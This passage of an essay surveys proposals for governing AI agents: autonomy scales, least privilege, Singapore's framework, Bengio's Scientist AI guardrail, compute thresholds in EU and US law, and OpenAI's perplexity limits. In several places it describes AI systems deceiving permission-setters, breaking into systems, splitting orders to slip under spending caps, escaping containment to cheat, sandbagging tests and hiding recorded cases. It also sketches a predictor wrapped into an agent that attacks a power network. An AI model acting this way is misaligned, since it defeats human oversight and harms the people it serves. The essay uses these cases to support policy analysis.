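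Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a regulator needs more than one scale. Besides autonomy, they grade an agent's *efficacy*, which combines how much the agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. They give AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 language model, with access to tools) the same autonomy score, 3 out of 5. But AlphaGo scores only 1 for efficacy because it can affect only a game of Go, while Claude scores 3 because it can operate a computer. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 on both scales.

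They would match supervision to these scores. Periodic review may be enough for a system with one automated task, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. They also take capability into account, since they consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's capabilities are significantly limited, its effects are wholly contained and its aims are robustly aligned with people's.

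Companies have started to adopt such scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for their own use, uses Feng's five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites the levels of driving automation as a precedent for basing regulation on a scale. Agents are harder to grade than cars because they do many different jobs. The hospital's agent might warrant level 4 for ordering bandages and level 1 for ordering morphine.

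### Limiting power instead of capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason for regulating what AI systems are allowed to do. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates capability from power, which is roughly the ability to change the world. People get their power mainly from their tools rather than from raw intelligence, so a highly capable system could still have little power if nobody gave it access to anything important. They think the idea of "superintelligence" becomes incoherent once capability and power are separated.

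On this view, a wider range of controls is useful. Besides human approval, Narayanan and Kapoor list auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and *least privilege*, the security principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. For the hospital's agent, least privilege would mean access to the pharmacy's suppliers but not to patient records. A circuit breaker might suspend all ordering if spending suddenly tripled.

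Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice conflicts with Cohen's. He wants controls on the resources needed to build dangerous planners, while they oppose policies that try to keep AI in few hands. They argue such policies concentrate power and create single points of failure, and would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents.

They also expect people and organisations to remain in control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, summarizes their prediction that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. Continued human control is probably the most important assumption in their argument, because it lets them treat power as something people grant and withdraw. Cohen would object that a sufficiently capable planner can acquire power nobody granted, by deceiving the people who set its permissions or breaking into systems it isn't supposed to use. On his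 view, limiting power works only while capability is also limited.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore adopted several of these ideas in January 2026, when it announced a framework developed by the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority at the World Economic Forum. The government's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as the first in the world to offer companies a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly.

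Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarizes the framework's four parts. Under it, organisations should assess the risks and limit an agent's powers before using it, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users information and training.

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that use another company's agent. A hospital that bought its ordering agent would therefore be accountable for the agent's mistakes whether or not it had followed the framework's advice. Osogami's scheme would go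 much further by requiring a regulator to approve the agent before anyone used it.

### Harm from a single output

A limit on consecutive actions does little if the first action is the harmful one. Osogami assumes that people can easily identify harmful actions and remove them from the list. That is plausible for launching a missile but much less so for writing a document, which he includes among the acceptable actions. A shopping list and instructions for making a pathogen both count as one action, though the danger of a document depends on what is in it.

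Osogami's own examples show how text can affect the world. Lawyers submitted a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A professor insisted on failing students after ChatGPT wrongly claimed to have written their papers. Fraudsters used AI-generated photos and news articles to convince a woman that she was dating an actor, and took €830,000 from her. The first two cases required no autonomous agent, and people carried out the deception in the third.

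He could reply that regulators should define permitted actions more specifically, allowing an agent to write purchase orders but not to write about chemistry. This would work for a specialized agent but not for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users expect it to write about almost anything. Someone would still have to test what information the model contains and control what it may reveal. Mitchell and colleagues accept a similar limit to their argument. They treat false information as a risk that comes from the underlying model at every level of autonomy, and claim only that greater autonomy makes it worse.

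### When approval becomes a formality

All these proposals depend to some extent on people paying attention. Suppose a large hospital group runs 100 ordering agents, each making 1,000 calls a day, with a limit of 20 calls between human reviews. Its staff must do 5,000 reviews a day. At two minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Raising the limit to 200 calls reduces this to about two people, but only if each review still takes two minutes while covering ten times as many calls. The group could also save money without changing the limit, by letting staff approve orders without reading them.

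If reviewers approve further calls without reading what the agent has done, the limit loses most of its value. Osogami's safety argument covers a sequence that starts from normal circumstances. After 20 calls the agent may have changed those circumstances, and the reviewer has to notice if it has. Without that check, two sequences of 20 calls amount to one sequence of 40, for which nobody has filed any evidence.

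Computer Weekly reports that the Singapore government's framework addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents that need only occasional approval, and warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They also point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that can do so without approval.

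As a partial answer, they would reserve this level of autonomy for work made up of many low-stakes decisions, where a careless approval does little damage. For high-stakes work, they prefer agents that leave the planning to the user, who then has to understand the job to do it. This gives up much of the labour saving that makes agents attractive.

Narayanan and Kapoor's controls are more useful here because some of them don't depend on anyone paying attention. If the supplier's software rejects any order above £500, the cap works even when the pharmacist approves every order without reading it. The agent could get past the cap only by splitting the purchase into smaller orders, which a daily spending limit could prevent, or by breaking into the supplier's software. Whether it could break in depends on its capability.

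## The case for building AI that explains and predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, thinks companies could build non-agentic AI instead of agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains data and answers questions with probabilities but has no goals of its own. It might supply some of the benefits that would be lost under Cohen and Bengio's proposed ban on long-term planners.

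### What makes a system an agent

Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars" of agency: affordances, intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it) and goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal). They argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger.

The Scientist AI design keeps intelligence but aims to eliminate goal-directedness, and it limits the system to one kind of action, computing a probability. Bengio and colleagues restrict both goal-directedness and the available actions as a precaution, because agency comes in degrees and either restriction might partly fail.

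A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developer counted mistakes on one type of image twice as heavily. A language model that has only learned to predict text isn't goal-directed by this definition either, though later training on human ratings usually makes it so.

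Bengio and colleagues don't want to build the final version of Scientist AI from a model that imitates human writing. The people who wrote the training text had goals, and a model that imitates them may also imitate their deceptions or their wish to survive. It could also exceed human abilities, since it draws on almost everything people have written and can run as many copies at once. Cohen viewed imitation more favourably in his 2024 interview, when he wanted to exempt pure imitators from the ban.

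### From data to theories to answers

Scientist AI has two components. A *world model* generates theories that explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their uncertainty.

The world model expresses its theories as statements about causes and effects. It doesn't choose a single winner but gives every theory a weight, following Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

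The first factor on the right measures how well the theory predicts the data. The second, called the prior, halves with each extra bit of information needed to state the theory, so simpler theories start with a higher probability.

Most of the data is text, and people write things that are false. The system therefore records "someone wrote that the Earth is flat" as an observed fact and treats "the Earth is flat" as an unknown. The person may have written it because it is true, because they were mistaken, or because they were lying. A user can then ask whether the claim is true, instead of what a person would probably say about it.

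The inference machine takes a question with its context, X, and a possible answer, Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. An exact calculation is usually impossible. Estimating how likely wet grass is after rain is fairly easy, but working backwards from wet grass to rain requires considering snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause. Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate this probability. The world model can generate practice examples for the network, much as a Go program can learn from games simulated from rules that fit on a page of code.

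In theory, each question has one correct answer, given the data and the prior, and more computing power brings the network closer to it. Bengio and colleagues hope this will make larger versions safer, whereas a more powerful agent is more dangerous if its goals are wrong. If a question rests on an impossible premise, however, the probability is undefined and any answer would satisfy the training objective, so the system should refuse to answer.

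The approach could also fail if the world model never generates the right theory, since averaging over wrong theories can't make up for that. Bengio and colleagues would include existing scientific theories among the candidates, but they can't guarantee that the system will find better ones. Researchers had tried the main training methods only on short theories in specialized fields, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI models.

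### One question, worked through

Suppose that eight patients on a hospital ward develop the same rash. The ward has just started using a new batch of an antibiotic and a new laundry detergent. A doctor asks whether the rashes will stop if the ward replaces the batch. X contains these facts and the assumption that the ward replaces the batch, and Y is "no new rashes appear in the following week". The world model proposes three theories (the numbers are invented):

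| Theory | Prior weight | Chance of these facts if true | Weight given the facts | Chance that the rashes stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The batch is contaminated | 4 | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| The detergent irritates skin | 2 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| A virus causes rashes in people taking this antibiotic | 1 | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Each theory takes one bit more to state than the one above it, so its prior weight is half as large. Multiplying the prior weights by the chances of the facts gives 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, or 60%, 20% and 20% of the total. The answer is the average of the predictions in the last column, using these weights:

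0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

A system that committed to the most likely theory would have answered 90%. In practice, the inference machine would estimate the 58% directly, and the doctor could ask for the theories behind it.

An agent would instead receive a task, such as "stop the rashes". It might order another batch, ask the laundry to change detergents, check the ward's records and continue until no new cases appeared. A busy ward might prefer this, since nobody would have to decide what to do about a 58% chance. But if the agent were rewarded for reducing the number of recorded cases, it could also succeed by making cases harder to record. Scientist AI could predict how many cases this would hide, but its training would give it no reason to prefer that anyone do it.

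Predictions can still change what they predict. If a bank's customers read a forecast that the bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure, while a reassuring forecast might keep the bank open. Either forecast could prove correct, so a system with a hidden preference could choose between them without losing accuracy. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave the choice to separate software with explicit criteria, such as preferring the forecast with less risk of harm.

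### Designing experiments and safer AI

The first intended use is scientific research. Scientist AI would propose theories and look for experiments likely to distinguish between them. People would carry out the experiments, and Scientist AI would add the results to its data.

On the hospital ward, the weights of 60%, 20% and 20% represent about 1.37 bits of uncertainty. A perfect laboratory test of the batch would remove 0.97 bits on average, because it would settle whether the most likely theory is true. A perfect test for the virus would remove only 0.72 bits. The system would therefore favour testing the batch.

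Choosing experiments by how much information they are expected to yield is itself a simple search over outcomes. Bengio and colleagues recognize that such a search might favour experiments that tamper with the source of the information. They would exclude these experiments and use a second copy of Scientist AI to reject any others that are dangerous or unethical.

Bengio and colleagues don't rule out agents forever, because they think people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a dangerous one. They also want Scientist AI to help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe one, and if so how. An untrusted agent might give misleading advice on this question or hide a flaw in the code it wrote for its successor.

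### The guardrail rule

Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail, checking an agent's proposed actions and blocking those too likely to cause harm. Because safety rules are often ambiguous, the guardrail would consider several interpretations of them.

Suppose a hospital's ordering agent wants to switch to a cheaper brand of insulin, and a safety rule forbids it to "interrupt patients' treatment". The guardrail gives 80% weight to the interpretation that patients must not run out of insulin, and estimates a 0.25% risk of that. It gives 20% weight to a broader interpretation that also forbids sudden changes of dose or device, which the switch has a 9% chance of causing. The overall risk is:

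0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.02

If the hospital has set a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the order. If it had considered only the more likely interpretation, it would have estimated the risk at 0.25% and approved the order. People have to choose the limit because it depends on how much risk they will accept.

The 2026 version compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and withholds the answer if

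log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α

The same comparison can apply to actions if there is a safe default. If switching brands raises the risk of harm from 0.5% to 2%, the difference in natural log probability is about 1.4, so with α set at 0.5, the guardrail blocks the switch. If the risk rises only to 0.6%, the difference is about 0.18, and the guardrail allows it.

This version works better where the background risk is already high. For an intensive-care patient with a 30% risk of dying whatever the agent orders, a fixed limit of 1% would block every order. But the comparison assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, and failing to order insulin can kill a patient. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding action is itself risky need a separate analysis.

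Small risks can also accumulate. If ten approved actions each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.18, together they could increase the risk from 0.5% to about 3%. The safety argument therefore needs the further assumption that the total risk stays below a system-wide limit. One suggestion is a running risk budget, which would cap total predicted harm much as Osogami's step limit caps the number of actions.

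### Policy and progress at LawZero

The 2025 paper is mainly a research plan and contains no draft law. It invokes the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. The authors want the world either to forgo superintelligent agents or to find a way to make them safe before building them. They ask policymakers to invest in safer alternatives, and call for legislation and treaties to deal with dangers that technical measures can't remove. They also hope countries will agree on limits more easily if they can get many of AI's benefits without agents.

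Bengio made the clearest request for public money when he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he wanted to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of leading models. Governments might have to pay a large share, because companies have less commercial reason to. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he thinks most leading companies still favour agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

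TRT World reports that LawZero started with $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports $40 million. Either amount is small for an organisation that hopes to see its system trained on the scale of the largest companies' models. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero needs to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

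LawZero's published work is largely theoretical. It includes a non-technical overview of Scientist AI and a paper on whether a model could tell that it is in training. LawZero's main publication of 2026, the formal safety argument, sets requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it and leaves testing of several important assumptions to future work. The case for Scientist AI therefore depends on arguments about a design, and there is little evidence yet about how a full-scale system would behave.

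### Whether a predictor could learn goals

A system trained to predict might learn goals even if its developers didn't intend it to. If they rewarded accuracy over a long period, for example, it could earn more reward by making the world more predictable.

Bengio and colleagues respond by training the predictor on a fixed set of data. Developers must never reward it for what happens after people use its answers, or use those results to choose between saved versions of the network. New observations can only be added to the training data for a later version. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a lasting plan harder to pursue.

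Bengio and colleagues state the requirement formally as a symmetry, which they call consequence-invariance. Suppose a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and published predictions influence the direction. A predictor that satisfies the condition can't steer the number to 5, because it would have to pull equally hard toward −5. It could still hold the number near zero, since swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged, and they acknowledge this gap.

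Another risk is that the world model adopts a theory containing an agent with a hidden agenda. Describing the agenda would make the theory longer, which lowers its prior weight: ten extra bits would divide it by 1,024. This penalty helps only if the agenda does nothing to explain the data. People have hidden agendas, so a good theory of human behaviour has to describe some, and the system has to represent them without acting on them.

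The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their scores on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

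The theorem is simple algebra if we assume that C and R are small, so most of the dispute is about those two numbers. As an illustration, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm to 100 users would require 100 wrong approvals per user. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 mistakes. They don't assume independence in the theorem itself.

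A skeptic could reply that such mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that learned to underrate the harm in friendly-sounding messages would make thousands of these mistakes for that one reason. If the same tendency improved its other predictions, training might make the tendency more common. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors could refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

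### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues accept that even a predictor with no goals can become part of an agent. A user could ask what an agent would do next to reach some goal, take that action, add the result to the next question and repeat. A short program could automate all of this.

A program that searches for the best action needs to know how likely each outcome is, and a good predictor supplies those probabilities. The program only has to add a list of actions and a value for each outcome. To break into a power company's network, it could list 200 commands, ask the predictor how likely each one is to lead to control of the network, run the best one and repeat. The predictor would remember nothing between questions, but the program could include a log of earlier steps in each one. The combined system would have memory, a goal and access to a terminal.

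Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that asking for an action plan could bring back some of the dangers of agents. If the system looks for plans with a high probability of success, the result may resemble reward maximization. Wentworth has a similar worry about asking an oracle to cure cancer.

Their first defence is to have another copy of Scientist AI check questions and answers, and withhold any that carry too much risk. They also put any agency a system needs into ordinary software outside the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this software as separate and auditable. This helps a developer acting in good faith, because an inspector can read the goal in the program instead of guessing what a neural network has learned.

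A goal that people can read may still be unsafe. A program that uses an excellent predictor to maximize reward over ten years has the same incentive to remove human control as any other agent in Cohen's argument. The 2026 safety argument explicitly excludes agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

The guardrail works against a malicious user only while someone else controls it. A company that runs Scientist AI on its own servers can check every question, but someone who steals a copy of the network can remove the check. A government that encouraged Scientist AI would therefore have to protect the network from theft and restrict who could connect it to tools. Those are controls on a highly capable system that isn't an agent, so even this approach needs some rules based on capability.

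### Misuse of accurate answers

Some harmful uses don't require an agent. Bengio and colleagues mention that people could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons, improve explosives or write propaganda for particular groups of voters. An honest predictor may be more useful for these purposes than a model that sometimes invents facts. Bengio told Fortune, in an interview that Infobae summarizes, that even a safe method could be misused and needs strong governance alongside it.

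The guardrail could withhold dangerous answers, but it would often have no information about who was asking. It would then have to either give an explanation of a software flaw to both security teams and criminals or deny it to both. The formal safety argument covers only danger that originates in the predictor, not deliberate misuse of an honest one. Scientist AI therefore addresses loss of control much better than misuse, and its value for policy depends partly on how much harm people can do with good advice alone.

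### A guardrail keeps agents in use

If the main product is a guardrail, Scientist AI will support agents more than it replaces them. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents Scientist AI to companies as a way to monitor and block the models they already run. A company that trusts the guardrail might give its agents more freedom, which could offset some of the safety gained.

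Bengio and colleagues designed the guardrail because they expect some developers to build agents despite the risks. Scientist AI could replace agents in jobs that mostly require explanation or prediction, including parts of scientific research. Whether it could compete with agents in other jobs depends on how much capability requires planning.

Cohen thought a powerful agent could win over reinforcement learners. Scientist AI has an advantage over them as an overseer because it receives no reward for what happens in the world, so an agent would have nothing obvious to offer it. The agent could still deceive Scientist AI, so Bengio and colleagues want this guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. For the most advanced agents, that could mean training a second system of similar size.

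A guardrail also can block only the actions that pass through it, so an agent that finds a way around it can act without approval. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio described incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. Bengio and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that stronger guarantees would require constraints on how developers build the agent itself. They proposed starting with a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails attached.

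## The case for regulating raw capability

People who want rules to target capability disagree about where the danger lies. Some think a highly capable model is dangerous in itself, because people can misuse it and anyone can turn it into an agent. Others agree with Cohen that planning is the danger, but doubt that regulators can detect it inside a neural network, so they want to regulate something easier to measure.

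Both groups might support the same law, but they would disagree about exemptions. Suppose LawZero finished Scientist AI and proved to a regulator's satisfaction that it has no goals of its own. Someone worried only about hidden planning could exempt it, but someone worried about misuse could not, because a system without goals can still help a terrorist.

### Capability as the hazard

Training a leading model takes months and thousands of specialized chips, while writing a program that turns it into an agent might take an afternoon. A regulator can realistically watch the few companies that train the largest models, but not everyone who might connect one to a terminal.

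OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a technical reason to focus on the model. Developers first use a large computer to *pretrain* the model, which learns to predict a huge body of data. They then use prompting, further training on selected examples or reinforcement learning to draw out abilities the model already has. Pachocki's example is GPT-4, which could reason usefully step by step in writing (*chain-of-thought* reasoning) before OpenAI trained later models specifically to do so. If most abilities are present after pretraining, much of the hazard exists before anyone decides whether the model will become a chatbot or an agent.

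Limits on autonomy also depend on whoever runs the model. Anyone who steals a model or downloads a publicly released one can ignore them.

OpenAI's leaders also see the capability gap between a system and its supervisors as dangerous by itself, even without misuse or hidden goals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports their warning that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

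Most capability rules require a developer to add safeguards once a model has a given capability, rather than prohibiting it outright, because a ban would also take the capability away from people who could use it for defence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. He also expects AI systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built or malicious AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

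### Compute as a stand-in for planning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, favours a much stricter limit, a ban on very large training runs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks tends to make it pursue goals, and that developers can neither choose those goals precisely nor read them in the network's billions of numbers. If they are right, regulators could not enforce a law against "systems with dangerous goals", whereas enforcing a ban on very large training runs would not require them to identify a system's goals.

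MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is a tenth of the threshold at which extra duties begin in the EU. Countries would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A lower cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to *post-training*, the further training that follows pretraining.

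Countries would also move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an NVIDIA chip common in AI data centres) to a registered site and monitor its use. At a realistic speed, 16 of these chips perform about 6 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Someone with a hidden cluster of that size could hardly break the main cap unless they joined many such clusters together. The treaty would restrict some research as well, because better training methods would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the cap.

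The treaty proposal also cites misuse and international instability, so its case doesn't rely entirely on the argument about hidden goals. But that argument best explains why the treaty would cap compute outright instead of allowing large models that pass tests. It also explains why the treaty's proponents accept a major drawback, which is that the cap would forbid the best-known attempt to build a capable system without goals. LawZero hopes to train that system, Scientist AI, on the scale of the leading models, which is far above the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Cohen's ban could allow such a system.

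### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve regulators' attention. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. But they also call it an imperfect proxy for risk, and they don't want regulators to choose safeguards based on compute alone. They think a model above the threshold should lead to notification, evaluations and risk assessments, and that the results should inform the choice of safeguards.

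For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A developer has to choose a model's size and reserve the chips before training, so it knows in advance whether the model will exceed a compute threshold. For example, a model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), needs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That takes roughly five weeks on 10,000 H100 chips.

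The filter saves most developers a lot of work. A company that makes a small program for sorting invoices does not have to hire biologists to find out whether the program could help someone build a weapon. Only the few developers with very large models have to pay for such tests.

A filter based on compute can also miss dangerous models, since a small model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses might be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on novels and websites. Heim and Koessler's argument is therefore strongest for general-purpose models, where more compute usually improves many abilities at once. Regulators would need another way to identify specialized models with dangerous abilities.

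### The triggers now in law

The EU AI Act uses this two-stage approach for what it calls general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk*. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer must then notify the European Commission, and can argue that its model is an exception. If the model stays in the class, the developer must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

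The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- the results of benchmarks and other evaluations
- the model's reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
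- the number of registered end users

Under the fifth criterion, the Commission can consider evaluations of a model's "level of autonomy" and "the tools it has access to", along with how many tasks it can do and how well it learns new ones. The EU therefore treats autonomy as one sign of capability. The Commission could use it to help bring a smaller model into the class, but the Act sets no level of autonomy at which duties begin.

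California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving work out of pretraining. All of these developers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

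SB 53 includes autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which requires no autonomy. It also covers a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or that evades its developer's or user's control. California therefore uses training compute to decide which developers have duties, and partly uses autonomy to define the risks they have to look for. A developer has no duties under the law if its models took less than 10^26 operations to train, however autonomously they act.

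New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue figures as California's law, but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident.

Setting a threshold at 10^26 FLOP rather than 10^25 makes a large practical difference. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from IT之家, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Most of a leading developer's new models can therefore fall below the state laws' threshold.

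### From a test result to a safeguard

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, show how an evaluation can determine what happens to a model. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while another could also use the model with its safeguards removed.

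The group without the model scored 25% on average and the group with it scored 63%, so the model improved plans by a factor of about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the added risk acceptable, while five times or more would be a significant danger. The result was below both figures, but each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true factor could have been as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%).

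Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, so it released the model with stricter protections as a precaution. These included better security against theft of the model and programs that monitor conversations for dangerous questions and answers about weapons. The test led to protections against the particular danger it measured, rather than a ban on the model or a limit on how long it could act alone.

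In this test, people set the goal, asked the questions and wrote the plans, so a regulator who looked only at autonomy would have had no reason to run it. The result is limited because a good written plan is much easier to produce than a weapon, and the volunteers may not resemble real attackers.

Evaluations of this kind address fears of misuse better than fears of hidden planning. Poor results in a well-run test are fairly good evidence that a model can't help an attacker much, unless the model has hidden goals, in which case it might do badly on purpose. This is probably the deepest disagreement between Heim and Koessler's approach and MIRI's. Heim and Koessler use compute to decide which models to evaluate, while MIRI's treaty would stop large training runs before there was anything to evaluate.

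### OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity

Compute measures what goes into a model. In his November essay Pachocki proposes a limit on a measure of what comes out, *perplexity*, which shows how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that really comes next at position i, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Log-perplexity, also called the *loss*, is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of either mean better predictions. Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on a collection of the company's own code. The middle column below converts each loss to the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the right token, assuming he used natural logarithms.

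| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | about 50% | Unknown |

The improvement from 37% to 47% looks small compared with the change in what the models could do. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and developers may not be testing for them. A limit on perplexity could therefore guard against abilities that no evaluation yet covers, which is its main advantage over a test for a specific danger.

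Perplexity also has an advantage over compute, because it reflects better training methods as well as larger computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone. The employee said a large part of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using compute more efficiently.

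Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes down. Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later and also proposed that the first limit depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

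Their trigger is capability, but the condition for going further is mostly about what models do when people can't see it, which is much closer to Cohen's concern than to the fear of misuse. A developer could meet that condition with a model that gives a terrorist excellent advice, as long as the developer could reliably see what the model was doing, so preventing misuse would require other safeguards.

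The proposal is voluntary so far. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, notes that OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Citing TechCrunch, it adds that outsiders can't verify the published values because they come from OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI's argument for a common standard is partly commercial. According to Anews, the company said pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September weakened its competitive position. It also said shared limits would let developers be careful without falling behind.

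### What a perplexity limit would miss

Pachocki acknowledges four problems with perplexity as a measure. Developers use different data, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and near that floor a tiny improvement might represent a large gain in ability. Perplexity also doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without improving its score.

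Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's losses and welcomed the effort to find shared measures, but saw serious drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. IT之家 gives the figures behind his main objection, which compare loss with scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many benchmarks:

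| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

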